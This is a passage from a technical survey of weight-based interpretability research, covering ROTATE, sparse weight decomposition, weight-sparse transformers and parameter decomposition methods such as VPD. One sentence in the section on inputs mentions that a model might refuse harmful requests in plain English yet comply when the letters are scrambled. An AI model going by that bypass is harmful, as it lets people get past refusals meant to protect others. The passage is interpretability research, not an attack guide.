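Together with the architecture, a model's weights determine its output for every possible input. An explanation built from them could therefore cover inputs that nobody has tried, and it wouldn't depend on which texts a researcher collected. The choice of texts made BERT's neurons seem to mean one thing on Quora questions and another on passages from novels. Weights can also reveal differences that activations don't. In the earlier x² example, only the output weights distinguished two networks that computed different functions. *Bilinear MLPs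 enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if researchers could account for nearly all of a layer's weights, they might be able to prove a limit on how far the rest could change the layer's output, which testing on samples can't do.

### Why single weights are hard to interpret

A neural network has far more weights than neurons. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons but about 124 million weights. Each neuron has 768 weights for reading the residual stream and another 768 for writing to it. Explaining every weight in this small model would take a researcher more than 200 years at one weight a minute without a break.

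A weight also means little unless we know what it connects. For example, a weight of 0.5 on the residual stream's twelfth coordinate can't be interpreted by itself, because the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. Re-expressing the weights in terms of learned latents only partly solves this, since many of the strongest weights that Ameisen and colleagues found this way had no effect on the text they examined.

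Nonlinearities also make weights hard to interpret, because a weight's effect can depend on the other inputs. For example, suppose a neuron has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 does nothing if x₂ is 0, but raises the neuron's value from 0 to 1 if x₂ is 1, even though the weight on x₁ is 1 in both cases. In *Weight-based interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues conclude that the only way to find out what a ReLU does is to give it an input. A researcher can list the cases for one neuron, but a language model has far too many possible combinations of active and inactive neurons to list.

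### The same weights on different inputs

Even someone who overcame all these difficulties could not judge a model's safety from its weights alone, because safety also depends on the inputs, and the weights don't record what people will type. The same weights can be safe on one distribution of inputs and unsafe on another. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests in plain English but comply when the letters are scrambled.

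This is right about what weights leave out, but both responses follow from the same weights. Someone who understood the mechanism could predict which inputs would cause trouble.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a harmless case of this. A small OpenAI model trained on Python code has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list has two opening brackets in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05 and the model closes only one.

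The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. The long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit explanation thus predicted behaviour on new kinds of input, which high faithfulness on ordinary lists would not have shown. The researchers used task prompts as well as weights to find the circuit, and they think it would be hard to trace without the prompts.

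### Reading a neuron's weights as words

One way to give weights a meaning is to compare them with the model's vocabulary, which people can already read. The unembedding matrix U, which produces the model's final logits, can also give every token a score for a neuron's weight vector w:

z = wU

If w is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, the tokens with the highest scores in z are the ones the neuron promotes. If w is a vector the neuron uses to read the stream, the scores suggest which tokens it responds to. In a polysemantic neuron, however, the top tokens may come from several unrelated concepts.

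*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) separates these concepts with a method called ROTATE, which searches for vectors close to w that give a few tokens extreme scores and the rest similar scores. It measures this by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores after rescaling them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The kurtosis is about 98 if one token in 100 scores 1 and the others score 0, but 1 if half score 1 and half score −1. There is some evidence that kurtosis tracks meaning. In Llama-2-7B, neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts had a median kurtosis higher than that of 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers.

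ROTATE turns w into a new vector v of the same length, and chooses v to minimise

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The cosine term keeps v close to w. Without it, the search could turn any neuron towards any direction that has a few extreme scores. Suppose w is (1, 1), words about dogs lie along the first axis, and words about music lie along the second. Turning w by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0) one way and (0, 1.41) the other. Avrahamy and colleagues call these rotated vectors vocabulary channels, so this neuron would have one for dogs and one for music. After finding a channel, ROTATE hides its top tokens and searches again, for 50 rounds per weight vector, without ever running the model.

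The test covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel and wrote some passages that fitted the description and some that didn't. For 46 to 71 per cent of channels, the fitting passages activated the neuron more strongly than the others. The figure was 33 to 49 per cent for SAE latents matched to the same neurons, and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline.

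Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the neurons' weights. Removing the channel that best matched an input nearly eliminated the neuron's response to that input, while removing another channel hardly affected it. This result partly follows from the method, because they matched each input to the channel closest to it in direction. The output test is more informative. They inserted a neuron's output vector into the model and used the model to generate a description of it. After they removed a channel, that channel's top tokens appeared 87 to 90 per cent less often. Removing a different channel made those tokens slightly more common.

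ROTATE's main advantage over activation-based descriptions was on texts that activated a neuron only moderately, as one would expect from the argument for weights. On these texts, a judge model chose ROTATE's descriptions over a strong set based on top-activating texts 63 to 69 per cent of the time. On the texts with the highest activations, ROTATE roughly tied with descriptions that combined top-activating texts with vocabulary scores.

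ROTATE still needs some data, because the language model that describes a channel is also given texts that match it. It works best in middle and late layers, where directions in the residual stream correspond more closely to tokens. It covers what a neuron reads and writes, but not the nonlinearity in between.

### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

ROTATE divides one neuron at a time. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide whole weight matrices. They approximate a matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. For an input h, written as a row,

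hW ≈ hAB = Σ zᵢBᵢ, with zᵢ = hAᵢ

where Aᵢ is column i of A and Bᵢ is row i of B. Each i is a unit that reads a few input coordinates, computes one number, and writes to a few output coordinates. Researchers can ablate these units just as they ablate neurons.

The product can't match W exactly with so few nonzero entries, so the method needs a way to compare errors. A weight's effect on the output depends on both its size and the activation it multiplies. Suppose an output is 1·h₁ + 3·h₂, where h₁ is usually around 10 and h₂ around 0.1. Dropping the 3 changes the output by about 0.3, while dropping the 1 changes it by about 10, so if there is room for only one weight, it is better to keep the 1. The standard version of the method therefore minimises the output error on activations from a small sample of text. A second version uses no data and minimises the error in W itself.

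Yan and colleagues compared the two versions on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, with 75 per cent of the entries removed. The version without data had a lower relative error in the weights (0.366, compared with 0.415), but the standard version kept the model's predictions closer to the original. The version without data still produced useful circuits, so the weights alone contain much of the information needed, but not enough to determine what to prioritise.

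In the same matrix, the standard method reached a low prediction error after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders needed roughly a million. When the two had nearly equal prediction loss, the standard method's circuits for four tasks also used fewer connections. The same was true in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. Two exact factorisations without zeros needed more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not from factoring itself.

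Comparing methods by their number of connections favours this one, because it limits connections directly and transcoders don't. A unit with few connections isn't necessarily readable, especially when those connections end in the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. Yan and colleagues inspected six of the top units for a number-comparison task. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two responded to syntax or names.

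Errors add up as the method replaces more of the model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a prediction loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, but after that training the replacement no longer purely describes the original weights.

### Layers that multiply their inputs

ROTATE and Sparse Weight Decomposition are methods for explaining existing models. Some researchers instead train new models whose weights are easier to read. This can show what a readable network looks like, but an explanation of the new model may not apply to any other.

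Pearce and colleagues make weights more readable by removing the nonlinear function from the MLP. Without SiLU, a gated neuron with input weight vectors g and u becomes a bilinear neuron:

h = (g·x)(u·x)

With two inputs, g = (1, 2) and u = (3, −1), this is

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

The three coefficients fully describe the neuron for every input. The layer can still compute nonlinear functions because it multiplies inputs together, but its weights act the same way for every input. For example, in the simpler neuron h = x₁x₂, raising x₁ by 1 always adds x₂ to the output. The ReLU neuron from earlier gives the same outputs when each input is 0 or 1, but it has no such general rule.

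With hundreds of inputs, the coefficients form a large table, so Pearce and colleagues summarise it using eigenvectors. For any chosen output, the table becomes a sum of squares:

output = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

Each vᵢ is a direction in the input, and λᵢ is its weight. For x₁x₂, the sum is ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The two terms cancel when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and the output is 1 when both inputs are 1.

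A six-layer language model trained on children's stories gave a similar result. One of its features is active at words like "not" and promotes words like "good". It activates only when a negation occurs together with a feature that would otherwise promote negative words. Its table had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue, and these two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, rising to 0.76 for large activations. Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand, but two terms also gave correlations above 0.75 for most features in two larger models.

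Researchers used only the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier to design patterns that, when added to an image, made the model more likely to misread it as a 3. Designing them required no training and no runs of the model, so this is one of the clearest cases of controlling a network by reading its weights.

Language models with bilinear layers did as well as those with gated layers for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same amount of data. The method is harder to apply to deep models, because its formula covers only one layer, and feeding one bilinear layer into another produces products of four inputs. In the middle of a deep model, a researcher also needs to know which output to analyse. Pearce and colleagues used SAE latents for this, which makes the method depend on activations and data again.

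### Transformers with mostly zero weights

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, one of which contains the bracket circuit, are trained to have few nonzero weights. After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tighten this limit gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also limit nonzero activations, much less strictly, to about one in four.

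The researchers tested whether this makes behaviours easier to isolate by writing 20 simple Python tasks and searching for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar prediction loss. For example, one model uses a circuit with nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

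At a fixed total size, sparser models had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Increasing the total size improved both, but the researchers found it hard to keep this benefit beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

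Small circuits can also mislead. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories and again found smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes (neurons or single channels) did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

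In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, where a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the circuits seem to have used this shortcut, since they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

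These failures resemble the problem with sheaves, where a search builds a circuit instead of finding one. They are evidence against the search, not against sparse training. Drori also replaced deleted parts with zeros, whereas OpenAI used average values. Drori suspects averages would have given more faithful results.

### When a single weight matters

A circuit shows what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a single weight can be understood over the whole training distribution. They use a narrow definition, under which a weight is interpretable if a short description correctly identifies the places in a text where it matters.

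In one method, researchers set a single MLP weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text, and find the tokens where its predictions change most. A language model examines these tokens, along with up to eight tokens on either side, and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false at every position. For example, one weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

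They score a description f by removing the weight everywhere except where f is true:

recovery(f) = 1 − [L(f) − L₀] / [L(∅) − L₀]

L₀ is the intact model's prediction loss, L(∅) is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L(f) is the loss with it restored only where f is true. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, recovery is 0.9. The reverse test restores the weight only where f is *false*, which should recover little. To pass, a description must recover at least 0.75 of the effect, its reverse must recover at most 0.25, and it must be true at no more than half of all positions. The last condition rules out descriptions that are true everywhere.

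Each weight's best description was tested on new text from the same source, because it might fit only the text it was based on. The strictest test used ten separate samples and required a reliably high average score.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
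| Dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (varied text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. On the strictest test, the sparse story model had about six times as many interpretable weights as the dense one. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the work, reports 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These figures match those from the easier test on one new sample.

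Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, though about a quarter of those with a large effect passed. Some may have failed because the descriptions can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

In a few cases, a neuron's weights showed more than its activation did. One neuron in OpenAI's model looked like a general detector of digits, but it had separate input weights for numbers with one, two and three digits. In the sparse story model, a neuron that seemed to detect verbs of speech had weights that raised its activation for "said" and "whispered", and others that lowered it for "thought" and "believed". The activation combines these contributions into one number, so it can't show them separately.

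Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their descriptions explain when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also didn't test whether the descriptions hold on a different kind of text. The descriptions explain weights but depend on a sample of inputs, so the objection about different distributions applies to them too.

### From sparse models back to ordinary ones

Dense models may fail this test because each of their weights serves many purposes. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides evidence for this from a small model with sparse activations instead of sparse weights. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active at once, and most were easy to describe. When the researchers trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons and had a mixture of their weights. If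 ordinary training produces similar mixtures, a researcher would have to separate them before reading the weights.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either training sparse models more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. The researchers first tried extraction by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They then changed a "quote type" channel in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but two edits can't show that the dense model performs the same computation.

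## Weights split into components by what each input needs

Parameter decomposition is meant to separate the functions that ordinary training may mix into each weight. It writes the weights as a sum of pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few on any one input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model that stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing the piece that stores this fact shouldn't change the output on prompts that don't call for it.

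### Two pieces of a small matrix

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and triples the second. We can write this matrix as the sum of two pieces, P and Q:

[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

Each piece has rank one, so it measures the input along one direction and outputs a multiple of one fixed vector. On the input (1, 0), P contributes (2, 0) and Q contributes nothing. We can multiply Q by any number from 0 to 1 and the output will still be (2, 0), but scaling P down would change it. P therefore has a causal importance of 1 on this input, and Q has a causal importance of 0. On (0, 1) these values are reversed, and on (1, 1) both values are 1.

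The same matrix can be split in other ways, such as

[2 0; 0 3] = [1 1; 1.5 1.5] + [1 −1; −1.5 1.5]

On (1, 0), these pieces contribute (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), so the layer needs both. If the network only receives multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), P and Q are the better split, because each input needs only one of them. If it only receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the other split is better for the same reason. The best split therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If nearly every input needs both pieces under either split, counting pieces gives no reason to prefer one split, so the method may struggle to separate functions that a model uses all the time.

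Causal importance also depends on later layers. If they ignored the second coordinate, Q would have a causal importance of 0 on every input. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to divide a matrix into rank-one pieces, would return P and Q regardless of the inputs or later layers. Unlike singular value decomposition, parameter decomposition can produce more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which in principle allows it to separate functions that operate on features in superposition.

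### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for the pieces:

1. They add up to the model's weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible on each input.
3. Removing any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need, completely or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the requirement of simplicity, the whole model could count as a single piece that every input needs.

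The any-combination rule guards against components that merely cancel each other out. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and someone writes this weight as 2 + M − M, with M = 5. Removing both M and −M leaves the weight at 2, but removing only −M makes it 7, and halving −M makes it 4.5. A test that removed all the components claimed to be unneeded at once would accept M and −M as unneeded, although they have nothing to do with the network. The any-combination rule counts both as needed, so this description has more needed components than writing the weight as 2.

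The rule also excludes decompositions that memorise their data. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and someone writes a weight of 2 as 2 + 2 + 2 − 4, assigning one of the 2s to each input. Each input then seems to need only its own 2, because removing the other three pieces leaves the output unchanged. This decomposition is a lookup table and doesn't explain how the network works. It fails the any-combination test because keeping two of the 2s gives a weight of 4.

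A decomposition that passes the test lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one prompt and another set does so on a second prompt, a model containing both sets should give nearly the right output on both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single prompts into explanations of behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model.

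### From gradient estimates to worst-case ablation

The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in January 2025. Apollo Research notes that its components don't have to match neurons, heads or layers, since the mechanism for a fact like "the sky is blue" might be spread over many neurons in several layers. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed for each input, then trained the components so that the few with the highest estimates could reproduce the output. Filan (2025) interviewed Lee Sharkey about the method and its tests on toy networks, including toy models of superposition, in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP.

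APD was impractical for larger networks because each component was as big as the whole model. For a model with 67 million parameters, 10,000 components would contain 670 billion numbers. Gradient estimates can also be wrong when the response is nonlinear, as in the earlier ReLU example.

Later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced these components with parameter subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single matrices. Storing a subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with a second network trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance. It tested these predictions by scaling down the subcomponents predicted to be unneeded by random amounts. In *brain dump on parameter decompositions*, guydar calls SPD a compromise because it finds mechanisms layer by layer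 and leaves joining them for later.

SPD's developers tested it mainly on toy models. Later work used it to find induction heads in a toy transformer and to decompose one layer of GPT-2 Small, but nobody had decomposed a whole language model. Attempts to do so revealed that random ablation rarely produces the most harmful combinations. Suppose 100 subcomponents are rated as unneeded, but 50 of them each raise a logit by 1 and the other 50 each lower it by 1, so that they cancel. Scaling each by a random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the logit by about 3, while removing only the 50 that lower it raises it by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random ablations alone and then searched for harmful combinations, they found some that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

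Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, therefore searches for harmful combinations during training. It also discourages subcomponents from combining unrelated functions. SPD could multiply subcomponents by slightly negative numbers, which made training unstable. A smaller change prevented this and removed most of the spurious splitting that SPD had shown under some settings.

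### The five training losses

VPD trains the subcomponents together with the network that predicts their causal importance. At each token position, this network gives every subcomponent a causal importance g, and VPD multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4, m can't fall below 0.4.

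| Loss | What it penalises | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's output when r is random | Unneeded subcomponents are removable in any combination |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks the r values that do most damage | Unneeded subcomponents are removable in any combination |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances | Each input needs few subcomponents |
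| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many positions need | Each subcomponent is simple |
| Weight difference | Any gap between the original matrices and the sum of the subcomponents | The subcomponents add up to the weights |

Both reconstruction losses measure the change in output by KL divergence. The adversarial loss matters most for the any-combination rule, but the random loss keeps training from stalling early on and from concentrating only on the worst cases. The weight-difference loss rarely reaches zero, so VPD adds the remaining difference to the sum to make it exact, and treats this remainder as unneeded on every input.

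The importance-minimality loss adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent p starts at 2 and falls to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss at first, but about 0.4 by the end, so training increasingly pushes small importances to zero.

This loss alone gives no reason to separate two unrelated functions that happen to fit into one rank-one piece. The frequency loss does. If s is a subcomponent's total of gᵖ over a batch of text, the loss adds

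s · log₂(1 + s)

Suppose a subcomponent performs one function at four positions and an unrelated one at four others. Its s is 8, which gives a penalty of about 25.4. Splitting it into two subcomponents with an s of 4 each reduces the total penalty to 18.6. If the subcomponent instead performed a single function at all eight positions, splitting it would double the penalty, because every position would need both halves.

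Bushnaq and colleagues settled on this formula largely by trial and error, and they aren't confident that it or the other losses are the best choices. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, so they use rank and frequency as proxies. The losses also have to be rebalanced for each new model. Too much weight on minimality ruins the reconstruction, and too little leaves too many subcomponents active.

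The dimensions given in the paper imply that the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model under study. The predicting network receives activations from every layer and can use tokens after the current position, which the model can't. VPD therefore describes weights, but it relies on activations, and on a network nobody has interpreted, to decide which weights an input needs. The ablations do at least test those decisions.

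### A small language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on the four-layer model from the section on attention. The model has 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a varied collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices, which hold less than half of the parameters. They allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 of these (2.1 per cent) had a causal importance above zero at a given position. The number per layer ranged from about 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last.

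The table shows how well different selections of subcomponents predict text, with the remainder left out.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, scaled down randomly where unneeded | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
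| All, multiplied by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. For example, keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero gives the loss the original model had 11.8 per cent of the way through training. The percentages fall steeply because the loss improves very slowly late in training, so a loss just 0.01 higher corresponds to almost 18 per cent less compute. The supposedly unneeded subcomponents also contribute something collectively, since keeping random fractions of them gives a lower loss than removing them all.

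Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's range of 8 to 27 per cent under ablation compares well with that, because VPD covers every layer. But the comparison assumes that both original models used their training compute equally efficiently, which may not be true.

The researchers tested whether subcomponents respond to coherent kinds of text by giving a language model sets of passages and asking it to pick the one on which a given subcomponent was not active. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders. Ignoring them is reasonable because it raises the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. Some subcomponents still seem to have mixed functions. One responds to women's names and text about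 women, but also to various scientific passages.

### Transcoders trained on the same objective

VPD's clearest apparent advantage over transcoders came from an unequal comparison. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD increased the prediction loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with the same number of active parts. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or total active parameters. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output, and the transcoders, as is usual, to match the output of each MLP.

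The researchers then trained transcoders on the final output as well. Each transcoder could receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from transcoders in earlier layers. The table gives the increase in prediction loss for per-layer transcoders trained each way.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
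|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched objectives, VPD no longer has the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts, as the best transcoders do better in the conditions they were trained for. But these transcoders fail badly when the conditions change, which suggests they learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does. Transcoders trained one layer at a time are less sensitive to such changes. They raise the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when each replaces a single MLP, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four are used together.

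VPD is stable partly because its training ablates random subsets of matrices, which creates conditions much like both of those in the table. A transcoder trained under equally varied conditions might also be more stable. The better argument for VPD is that its pieces always form weights for the original architecture, with the original nonlinearities. A transcoder is a different kind of network that can learn computations the original couldn't perform.

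### Larger dictionaries and repeated runs

The any-combination rule should prevent feature splitting in VPD. If training split one function into many specialised copies, as in the sum 2 + 2 + 2 − 4, an ablation that removed the −4 but left several copies on would make the output too large.

To test this, the researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. Each run ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 in use. These counts use a different threshold from the one that gave the figure of 9,972. Accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per position also stayed about the same. The transcoders used nearly all their available latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't simply use as many subcomponents as it is given.

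A second test is harder to interpret. The researchers counted how often a latent or subcomponent in a small run had more than one close match in a larger run. This was true of 57 per cent of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, but only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. The low VPD figure doesn't necessarily mean that the larger run preserved the same subcomponents, because VPD subcomponents from different runs were generally not very similar, and those with no close match also lower the figure.

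Runs with different random seeds showed the same inconsistency. The cosine similarity between each direction in one run and its closest match in another, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.52 for the directions that VPD subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower than VPD, at 0.44 for per-layer ones and 0.35 for cross-layer ones, but those trained in the usual way scored much higher, at 0.81 for per-layer ones and 0.61 for cross-layer ones.

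Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network might have a range of equally faithful decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. That would fit the evidence that a behaviour can have more than one circuit. It also means that a readable subcomponent from one run isn't necessarily *the* mechanism, and that researchers should check whether their conclusions hold in another run.

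### Six subcomponents or 150

Even 205 subcomponents per position are too many to study for a single prediction, so the researchers trained new causal importances for particular outputs. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". This search, run without random or adversarial ablation, returned just six subcomponents. They form two chains, one that carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and one that responds to "lost" and promotes object pronouns. Together, the six subcomponents alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, more than the full model does. They also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

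Choosing the ablations adversarially reduced the probability to less than 0.0005, even though all six subcomponents stayed intact. A search that included adversarial ablation returned 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are enough to produce the answer but omit most of the computation involved, including whatever suppresses other answers. They suspect the same is true of many circuits in the literature, because few search methods use adversarial ablation.

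The collapse under adversarial ablation doesn't prove this by itself, since the model never undergoes such ablations when it reads text. A second example gives better evidence. On "< u , v >", the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v". Removing the second layer's attention-output subcomponents at "v" from the full model reduces this to 0.015, so the model depends on them. The researchers then removed the same subcomponents from a graph of 158. With everything outside the graph switched off, the probability stayed close to 1, as if that layer didn't matter. Under adversarial ablation it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

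A similar prompt about a prince gave a graph of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the graph for the princess prompt. A small graph of six subcomponents predicted "his". When the researchers ran the princess prompt through only those six, the model again predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns unless the text indicates otherwise. This is a modest example of an explanation of one prompt leading to a hypothesis about others.

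### Making every emoticon look surprised

If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";(". A colon doesn't always begin an emoticon, so the model has to recognise from context when one has begun. Several subcomponents in the third layer's MLP were active almost only in such contexts. The researchers replaced the vector that one of these subcomponents writes with a multiple of the unembedding direction for "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o".

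LoRA is a common method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With only ten training examples, it caused less unwanted change than the manual edit in the text around emoticons, but more across text in general. With 947 examples, it caused less in both. Manual editing may therefore be most useful where labelled examples are scarce.

Goodfire presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds real computational machinery. But the full paper describes the example as cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. One successful edit shows that this subcomponent can be used to control the model, but not that most of the other 10,000 would work as well.

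The hackathon project *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* provides a little outside evidence. It fine-tuned the same model through its subcomponents, and performance improved immediately when the author switched to the single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Like the emoticon edit, this case is exploratory, but it suggests that the descriptions can help someone decide which weights to train.

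### How much robustness to demand

VPD fails its own any-combination test when the search for harmful ablations is thorough enough, which is the most serious weakness in the results. The researchers measured KL divergence from the original model after different numbers of search steps. Every search altered only subcomponents rated as at least partly unneeded.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
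| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the search has found ablations that leave the model far worse than one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a divergence of about 8. Many of the subcomponents rated as unneeded therefore don't meet the strict definition, under which any combination of them could be removed without harming the model.

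But perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. Suppose the 100 subcomponents that raise or lower a logit in the earlier example belong to 100 unrelated circuits in superposition, and the current input uses none of them. Each adds a little interference, and the effects normally cancel. If a search removes only the subcomponents with negative effects, the remaining effects can add up to a large error. Counting all 100 as needed would make the explanation much longer, but a researcher would learn almost nothing more about how the model handles that input.

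Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem by making the search use the same r values for all 128 passages in a batch. Interference differs from passage to passage, so a combination that causes damage through interference in one passage is unlikely to do so in the rest. Damage throughout the batch is more likely to come from a systematic flaw in the decomposition. The results after 160 steps are therefore more worrying, because the search couldn't adjust the r values to individual passages.

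The researchers have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they propose judging it by the ablations that people would realistically perform. For example, someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. This should not affect the model's behaviour on other text, but the decomposition wouldn't have to withstand every combination of ablations that an optimiser could find. This standard is sensible for editing, but it is harder to apply to the larger aim of combining explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model, because nobody knows which combinations that would involve. The researchers say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for that aim.

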